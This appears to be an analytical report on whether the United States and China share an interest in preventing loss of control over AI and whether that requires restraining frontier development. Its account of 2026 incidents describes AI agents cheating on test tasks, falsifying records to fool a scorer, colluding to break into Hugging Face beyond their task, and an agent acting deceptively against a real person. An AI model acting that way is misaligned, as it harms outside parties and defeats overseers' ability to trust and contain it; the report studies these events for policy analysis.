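# Loss of control over AI as a shared US–China danger, and whether reducing it means restraining the capabilities both are competing for

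## What loss of control means and why frontier AI is contested

The United States and China lead the world in building artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments regard the most advanced systems as a source of national power. Many researchers and some officials think these systems could escape human control and harm both countries. People disagree about whether the two countries can cooperate against a danger that comes from the technology they compete over. The answer depends partly on what the danger is and partly on why both governments want the technology.

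### Loss of control and its degrees

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them, though definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, counts only cases in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It leaves aside the slower process in which people lose control by handing too many decisions to machines.

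*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, sets a lower threshold. The panel, which the UN General Assembly established, defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It was writing after July 2026, when AI agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions with little supervision) broke out of a test at the American company OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That episode fits the panel's definition much better than the earlier one, because people regained control. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first group and co-chairs the panel, so the difference probably does not reflect a dispute between camps. Still, two officials could both promise to prevent "loss of control" and have very different events in mind.

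Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, deal with this by splitting the concept into three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main case.

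One incident they discuss falls at the low end. A coding assistant wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, but people regained control of the assistant without much trouble.

They based the three degrees on 130 works about the implications of advanced AI. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in these works, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They used that cost as a proxy for both severity (how many people a scenario harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, which is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that US agencies used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event.

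The method is rough, as they partly admit. They used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph effectively has one dimension. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so none falls in the lowest degree, deviation. The labels are still useful as rough categories. Strict loss of control is by definition a disaster for every country, whereas a deviation is usually a problem for whoever runs the system. Bounded loss of control could fall anywhere in between, and much of the argument over shared interests is about this middle degree.

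This scale is easy to confuse with the warning levels, from 0 to 5, that Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose in *AI Loss of Control Risk* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Those levels mostly grade how much evidence has accumulated. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research settings, and at level 3, several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern. Level 5 is the first at which control mechanisms have failed, with harm at scale.

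Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for severe loss of control. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as acting autonomously on long plans, deceiving people, evading monitoring, recognising when they are being tested and copying themselves to new machines. They would also need to tend to use those capabilities against human control. And people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity to do so, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

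They judged from evidence up to December 2025 that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, although these were improving. Some experts found human extinction plausible, while others held that AI would never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch the problem first. The UN panel had newer evidence in September 2026 and still did not predict severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

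### Misalignment

The second condition involves misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Misalignment arises because developers train a modern system on examples and feedback, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what it will learn.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong. The first is that the training goal is a poor stand-in for the real one. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers right more often. The second is that the system draws the wrong general lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

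Neither case involves malice, and loss of control does not require the machine to be conscious. Loss of control is also distinct from misalignment. A misaligned system with few abilities and no access to anything important is mostly a nuisance, and Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction could trigger loss of control even if researchers solved misalignment entirely.

### Misuse, malfunction and military use

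Three other dangers often come up in the same discussions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) helps tell them apart by sorting AI risks according to who or what is mainly responsible.

In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm. When a criminal gang has an AI system write malware, the system is doing what the gang wants.

An ordinary malfunction is a failure that doesn't come from the system pursuing a goal, as when a chatbot told bereaved passengers about a reduced fare that did not exist. Bengio and colleagues also classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside reliability problems like this one. But their loss of control scenarios involve a system that actively undermines the people overseeing it, which takes far more capability than giving wrong fare information.

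A state that fields a weapon able to choose its own targets has deliberately removed a human from the targeting decision, and its commanders can, at least in principle, withdraw the weapon. Grey and Segerie therefore class autonomous weapons under misuse.

The categories overlap in some cases. Someone could instruct an AI system to escape control, and an army could come to depend on automated decisions it no longer understands. But the distinction matters between rivals. A government may hope to gain from a cyberattack or a new weapon because the harm falls on someone else. It is much harder to see what it could gain from a system that nobody directs.

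### What the two countries compete over

Frontier development means building AI systems more capable than any that exist. Developers train a large model on enormous amounts of data, refine it with further training, and increasingly let it use more computing power on each problem. By early 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, which limits the contest to a small number of companies.

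Much of that money goes on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. In practice this means specialised chips in large data centres and the software that makes them work together. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI itself is harder to count than planes or missiles. Chips are easier to count because they are physical objects. A large share of the advanced ones come from Taiwan, whose status China disputes.

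This makes compute an obvious place for a government to apply pressure. US export controls limit China's ability to buy or otherwise access advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The US Commerce Department issued the first broad set in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since. Washington has justified them mainly on military grounds, but to the extent that they work, they also keep Chinese AI developers short of compute. The controls differ from a limit that both countries accept, because the US imposes them on China.

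Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The worry is that better systems will speed up AI research, which will produce still better systems, leaving people less and less time to test each one. Nobody has achieved fully autonomous self-improvement, but parts of the process have begun. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports the American developer Anthropic's figures that its Claude models had written more than 80% of its newly merged code as of May 2026, and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and the quantity of code is a loose guide to the pace of research.

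How fast the loop will turn is one of the larger disagreements in the field. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI takes over AI research, and thinks developers should probably slow down now. Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. Sceptics doubt that the loop will ever run away. The answer matters greatly to the rivalry because a runaway loop could turn a small advantage into a very large one.

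### Why governments want frontier capability

The most general reason frontier AI is contested is economic growth. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. Economic growth might speed up by a similar factor, though it could well run into physical limits first. On one view, AI will speed things up much less than the survey suggests, because even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they make anyone richer.

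Faster research is attractive even when it falls well short of such extremes. By the end of 2025, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and a state whose scientists have the best AI assistants might expect to gain in medicine, materials and weapons.

Cyber operations are a nearer-term reason frontier AI is contested. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same ability can help defenders repair their systems and attackers break into them, and it is unclear which will benefit more. Either way, an intelligence service would not want its rival to have the better tool.

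AI can also help with military planning by sifting large amounts of data and shortening the time a commander needs to reach a decision. Some analysts fear that very advanced systems could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would undermine its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the attacker had an AI far cleverer than any human. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of this could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Similarly, a government may be unwilling to come second in frontier AI even if it is not sure the technology will be decisive.

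In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. President Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people.

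Companies build most frontier AI. In late 2026 the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also training large models. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM series. The technology conglomerates Alibaba and Tencent make the Qwen and Hunyuan models, respectively.

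Severe loss of control would require several of the abilities that governments want from these companies. An agent that can carry out a long plan unaided and find holes in other people's software is valuable to a ministry of defence, but if it is misaligned, the same abilities make it hard to contain. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about what the two countries should do.

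According to the shared-interest argument, loss of control threatens both countries, so they should cooperate against it separately from their rivalry. The restraint argument is that the two governments cannot separate this cooperation from the rivalry, because serious protection against loss of control requires slowing the frontier development that each is competing to lead.

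## The argument that both countries face the same danger

The shared-interest argument has four steps, and someone can accept some of them while rejecting others:

1. Advanced AI may escape human control.
2. If it did, the harm would reach both the United States and China, whichever of them had built the system.
3. Each country therefore gains when the other's AI becomes safer.
4. The two countries can pursue that gain apart from their other disputes.

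The first three premises are about the danger. The fourth is about what rivals would give up by adopting safety measures and what they can agree on, and the report covers the evidence on it later.

### Whether advanced AI may escape control

The theoretical case for the first premise is that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction. Rendall and colleagues, who set out this argument, accept that nobody knows how likely such a system is. They quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

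In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without open access to the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages they left for one another. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research.

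About 1,200 AI agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, most of it between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents did this to get a better test score. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the way the instructions required. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging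 Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents' reasoning, as the investigators describe it, is more worrying than the motive. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, partly from a general inclination to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries they had falsified, although all the examples the investigators found were small trials. Where agents explained why, they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

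The way the attack ended is also worrying. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, largely because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI then began shutting the test down.

A smaller incident followed in Britain, where the government's AI Security Institute (2026) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test on 28 July. It found that in 10 of the test's 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, 17 of them came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the institute called one sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained,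 potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The person turned down the code the agent offered. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), it wrote that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for severe loss of control. These incidents are the strongest evidence for one of them, the tendency to act against human limits, and weaker evidence for the other two. The agents showed some of the relevant abilities, and by working together they did things that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent of similar ability could have done. But neither incident involved a system that people could not stop once they had noticed it.

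The investigation also left a lot unsettled. Its scope, agreed in advance with OpenAI, did not cover whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, whether their behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

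One reply from sceptics is that the agents were following someone's instructions too literally. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. This is true, but it is a weak objection to the first premise, because the theory doesn't require malice. An agent that breaks into an unrelated company for a test score is a fairly good illustration of a system pursuing the wrong goal.

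The objection is stronger against predictions of catastrophe. An agent that is only trying to pass a test has little reason to resist people after the test ends, whereas the worst scenarios involve lasting goals. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and begun gathering access and information that might help the group, which is a little closer to the behaviour that theorists fear. But the group was disorganised, and its members sometimes got in one another's way.

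Another reply is that the conditions were artificial. OpenAI ran its test with reduced safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the British institute disabled some of the models' safeguards, deliberately gave the agents internet access and did not explicitly tell them what they were prohibited from doing there. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, nobody can buy the versions of the models that the institute tested, and the institute itself asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

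The sceptics' best point is probably that the institute had removed the models' safeguards, so the figure of 10 runs in 122 doesn't show how often commercial products misbehave. But the institute removed them to find out what the models could do at their most capable, and a defence ministry that wanted AI for cyber operations would have the same reason to do so. Some commentators have suggested that the incidents were a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely, because outside investigators read the transcripts and a government body reported a similar failure of its own.

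The largest gap is between these events and a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the July agents did little damage only because their abilities were limited. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with no worse intentions could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be far above the line that Stix and colleagues draw between a deviation and a bounded loss of control. But his scenario is an extrapolation, and developers will also be improving their defences in those months.

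Some sceptics object to any reasoning about machines much cleverer than people. James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, without being improbable.

The first premise is only that AI *may* escape control. The events of 2026 make that harder to deny, but they do not show how likely it is. Not knowing the likelihood matters little for modest cooperation, such as a telephone line for reporting incidents, but it matters a great deal if cooperation means giving up a lead in the technology.

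### Whether the harm would reach both countries

The second premise is plausible for some kinds of failure and wrong for others.

Rendall and colleagues think that a superintelligent system could easily copy itself across the internet to machines in many countries, as computer viruses do now. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send copies of itself to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Such a system would have no reason to spare the country that had not built it. It would need computing power, much of which is in the United States and China.

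The 2026 incidents already had victims outside the laboratories. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and in the British case models from American companies acted against outsiders while a foreign government was testing them. China's internet filtering might slow such a system down, but Beijing would be unwise to rely on it against a system that is good at finding holes in software. Both countries would clearly lose, though perhaps not equally, since one might have better defences or depend less on the systems that failed.

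Now suppose a utility in one country gives an AI system control of the power grid, and the system ignores its operators and causes a long blackout. People have lost control of it, and the damage could run to many billions of dollars, but the other country still has electricity. That country would lose some trade, though it might also gain if its government mostly cares about its strength relative to the first country.

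The rival could still be drawn in by mistake. In the first hours of a blackout, Washington might take an AI failure for a Chinese cyberattack. Rendall and colleagues warn that miscalculation is especially likely in a crisis where leaders face a flood of AI-generated data and have little time to decide. This gives China a good reason to want Americans to have a reliable way to find out and explain what happened, but a much weaker reason to want American grids to be safe.

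Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe one way local failures might add up. Rapid advances in AI could cause a series of disruptions, each leaving societies less able to deal with the next, until they collapse beyond recovery. If that is right, each country has some stake in preventing the other's blackouts. But the argument depends on many failures compounding across borders, which is more speculative than the harm from a system that spreads by itself.

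The third case is a system that stays loyal to one government. If the United States built a superintelligent system that did exactly what the president ordered, nobody would have lost control of AI in the sense used here. To Beijing, though, it might look much like a loss of control, because no one in China could correct or stop a vastly more powerful machine acting on the world. The harm would fall on China alone, and the United States might regard the outcome as a triumph.

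Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list a separate danger, the catastrophic misuse of AI that works as its owners intend. They also suggest that this risk and the risk of losing control may move in opposite directions, since learning that misaligned AI is unlikely to take over could make misuse more likely. This complicates the shared-interest argument, because better methods of preventing misalignment would protect both countries from a system that spreads across the internet but would also make it easier for either to build one that reliably serves its own government.

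A loyal system may not stay loyal, however. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, so the most powerful systems are likely to come from states trying to increase their influence. A government that trains a system to outwit and overpower a rival is encouraging some of the tendencies that would make the system dangerous to its owners. A country building a loyal system may therefore be raising the risk of creating one that escapes.

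A defender of the shared-interest argument can answer these objections by limiting the second premise to systems that could spread beyond the country that built them. This version is much easier to defend, but it covers less than people usually mean by AI safety. It would exclude much work on reliability in power grids, hospitals and cars.

### Whether each country gains from the other's safety

For systems that could spread, the third premise seems to follow directly. Rendall and colleagues write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, so every state has a reason to publish solutions to the alignment problem. As a precedent, they cite the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

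The precedent is helpful but imperfect. A lock on a Soviet warhead made an unauthorised launch less likely without making the warhead more destructive. But an alignment method may make an AI system more useful as well as safer, because people can give more important work to a machine that does what they intend.

The shared-interest argument shows at most that the same loss of control over AI would harm both countries. It does not show that each government thinks such an event is as likely to start in its own laboratories as in the other's.

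Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American official thinks a carefully built American system would have a 5% chance of escaping control and a carefully built Chinese one a 15% chance, and that either escape would be a disaster for both countries. Suppose also that only the first very powerful system matters and that each country is equally likely to build it. The official then puts the overall risk at 10% and thinks it would fall to 5% if America were certain to build the system first. A Chinese official with the estimates reversed would want China to build it first for the same reason. The two agree about how bad a loss of control would be, but they end up racing to prevent it because each thinks their own country's system would be safer.

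Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument of this type in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would let it use some of that lead to spend extra time on alignment at the critical moment. He thought it could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe two further reasons for thinking that faster development could be safer. Researchers may need to study very capable systems to learn how to align them, since results from weaker ones may not carry over. Capable AI systems might also do much of that research. A country that trusts its own developers could therefore conclude that moving faster is responsible.

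Their first reply is that racing changes how safe one's own system is. They use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it can handle more capability than it has built. Tests can warn that its systems are about to exceed what it can handle, but a warning does little for a developer that cannot risk stopping. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of systems also has half as long to help with safety research before the next one replaces it.

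Suppose, in the invented example, that racing raises America's chance of arriving first from 50% to 80%. If haste added no risk, the official's estimate of the overall risk would fall from 10% to 7%. So if haste adds more than three percentage points to the risk from whichever system wins, racing makes America less safe, even by the estimates of an official who thinks American developers are three times as reliable as Chinese ones.

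That calculation assumes that China builds carefully if America does. If China would race regardless, an American slowdown would make China's riskier system more likely to arrive first without making it any safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race anyway. They think nobody can be certain of this, and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race too.

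They also point out that being first may not determine which country's system matters. In 2025 they judged that AI companies could not prevent a determined state from stealing their models. That state would then run the stolen model under its own safeguards, so how well the original developers supervised it would matter much less.

Rendall, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to Aschenbrenner himself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the 2025 paper, so the two replies are not independent. They argue that his plan depends on America reaching superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidating China into accepting a safety regime or disarming and overthrowing the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. The plan also requires Washington to want to use its lead for safety,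 and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

The last point is about one administration, and another might behave differently. The replies are also stronger against an all-out race than against trying to keep a modest lead and actually using it for safety. Whether a country has enough margin to do this depends partly on the size of its lead.

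The events of July also bear on how much a government should trust its own developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. By OpenAI's account, in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining access to the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

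None of this shows that Chinese developers are more careful. The public knows about these incidents because American and British organisations disclosed them, and an American official could reasonably cite this openness as a reason to trust American laboratories more. A Chinese official could read the same reports and conclude that American companies are the ones to worry about. Both may sincerely believe that their own side's system would be safer, but at least one must be wrong.

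Distrust of the rival is a reason to help it reduce its risk as well as a reason to race. The less the American official trusts Chinese developers, the more America gains if they become safer. If Americans could share methods that cut the Chinese risk from 15% to 5%, the overall risk would fall to 5% whichever country arrived first, the same as if America were certain to win without compromising safety.

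The main remaining reason to refuse is that an official may fear a Chinese superintelligence that obeys Beijing more than one that obeys nobody. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this ranking may be mistaken, since human extinction could be far worse than domination by an adversary. But for an official who fears the obedient system more, a safer Chinese AI programme is unwelcome, even though an escaped system would harm both countries.

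## Whether Washington and Beijing believe in the danger

Even if an escaped AI system would harm both countries, a government that does not expect an escape is unlikely to act on their shared interest in preventing one. Official statements are weak evidence of what either government believes, because both know that foreigners read them. The requirements a government places on its own companies are better evidence, since a government that takes loss of control seriously should be willing to make them address it.

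### What Chinese officials and scientists have written

The most explicit Chinese passage on this danger is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released it. TC260 writes technical standards, and the other body handles computer emergencies. According to the English version quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), AI might one day leap in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, "thereby creating risks of vying with humanity for control". That is close to what Western researchers mean by loss of control.

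The remedies are more modest. The first principle in an appendix is that developers should build human control into critical stages of a system so that people keep the final decision. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. An off switch is sensible, but it helps only if somebody knows to press it, and OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

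None of this binds a Chinese developer. The drafters also sort AI risks into five levels, up to "extremely serious", and TC260 has invited experts to help write a national standard for grading AI applications, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. But they think control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and the standards China had completed from the first framework, issued in 2024, dealt with labelling AI-generated content.

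Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is even more sceptical. It describes a government that has become cautious about new laws and an academic debate with little effect on policy.

The Chinese vocabulary makes the documents harder to interpret. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may have censorship or hacking in mind. The framework also warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a worry about terrorists. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of AI loss of control in the Chinese literature. Its own general account covers both a machine that fails to work as people intend, which could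 include an ordinary breakdown, and people who lose the ability to manage it.

President Xi Jinping used "loss of control" in the stronger sense in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, calling for AI to remain under human control at all times and for measures against loss of control to keep up with the technology. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, says AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse, and that the aim is not to shackle its development. As proof that China acts on these concerns, it lists an amended cybersecurity law, rules on synthetic media and generative AI, and ethical standards. None of these is a specific duty to keep a highly capable system from escaping.

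China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, presented in July 2025, is mainly about widening access to AI rather than preventing loss of control. A Fudan University report describes China carrying it out by supplying open-source models (which anyone can download and adapt), helping poorer countries build their own capacity, and working through multilateral bodies. Its main complaint is that a few countries and companies hold the technology. On that view, a pact between the two leading powers to limit frontier AI could seem to add to that concentration.

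The most telling document may be an article that the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published on 13 September 2026. He lists six risks:

- hostile propaganda that threatens the political system
- more powerful cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks of data
- the use of technological monopoly to hold other countries back
- strain on law and social governance
- changes in warfare

Chen's list does not include AI escaping human control. He comes closest in the fifth item, where he writes that opaque algorithms can amplify bias and that automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible (Chinese text reproduced in 金融界, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*, 2026). He names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but as signs that some countries can now find and exploit software flaws in bulk. He wrote this two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging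 Face on their own.

Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen did not mention the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. That omission means little, since Amodei's essay had appeared only the day before. Chen's list matters more, though a minister responsible for catching spies would naturally focus on espionage. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he proposes a platform to monitor AI risks, quicker legislation and more research on chips and software. The platform might detect a runaway system, while the research would help China catch up.

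Chinese scientists have gone much further. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western experts. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded the Tsinghua centre behind the glossary, has also taken part. In early 2025 she complained that worsening relations with Washington were damaging joint work on the risks. These people have access to officials, and the framework's drafters drew on many of China's leading laboratories and universities. But their statements do not commit state bodies such as the Ministry of State Security.

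The evidence suggests that parts of the Chinese state consider loss of control possible but treat it as a distant problem. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice. They also point out that the Communist Party has its own reason to worry, because a system beyond human control would be beyond the party's control too.

### What American officials and companies have written

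President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to give the government the safety test results for models that posed certain dangers, including the ability to evade human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. David Sacks, then his chief adviser on AI, defended the decision by saying that the order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

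Trump's main AI policy document, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, opens by stating that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, summarises its main proposals as removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state-level AI rules and buying more AI for the government, especially for defence. The plan puts no limit on what companies may build. It does propose research on how to interpret and control AI systems, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This research is useful and may reduce the chance of losing control, but its purpose in the plan is to let the government use powerful AI with more confidence.

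Trump's officials have disagreed about how powerful AI is likely to become. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that artificial general intelligence was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks thought America would win if the world ran on its technology rather than China's, which makes the race a competition for customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. All three statements predate the incidents of July 2026, but that September the president still played down calls for a slowdown, saying America was ahead of China.

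Biden's team had been much more willing to believe that such AI was coming. According to Transformer, important members of his administration came to think it could arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. They responded by restricting China's access to chips. So in Washington, stronger belief in the technology's power has gone with more effort to keep China behind, as well as more concern for safety.

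Congress has passed no general law requiring developers to guard against loss of control, and its advisory commission on China has called for a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders instead called for international cooperation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

Of all the parties involved, American AI companies believe most strongly in the danger, but several of them also promote the race. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, recalls that Amodei warned in 2017 that a US–China race could produce "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2024 Amodei was proposing that a coalition of democracies scale up quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. In his September 2026 essay, he wanted the industry to slow down and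 the chip controls to continue. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for AI training.

Transformer suspects that commercial interest explains much of this. It cites a report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. The suspicion is reasonable for companies that want contracts or lighter regulation. It is less so for a company that asks for limits on itself, though such limits could benefit a firm that is already ahead.

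### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Critics of the race narrative argue that only Americans describe a contest to build superintelligence, while Beijing wants to spread useful AI through its economy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer based its article on a paper he co-wrote, so these three sources are not fully independent.

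Their evidence is still fairly good. China's most comprehensive AI strategy is the AI Plus initiative of August 2025. Cowhig's translator's introduction to Chen's article (2026) lists the initiative's six fields as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Transformer found no reference in the initiative to general AI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore paths towards it, and the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence can also mean simply "general-purpose" AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

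Beijing's actions suggest the same. It has not gathered China's computing power into one effort, which Transformer regards as necessary for a serious state attempt at general AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington has been inconsistent, loosening export controls several times and allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

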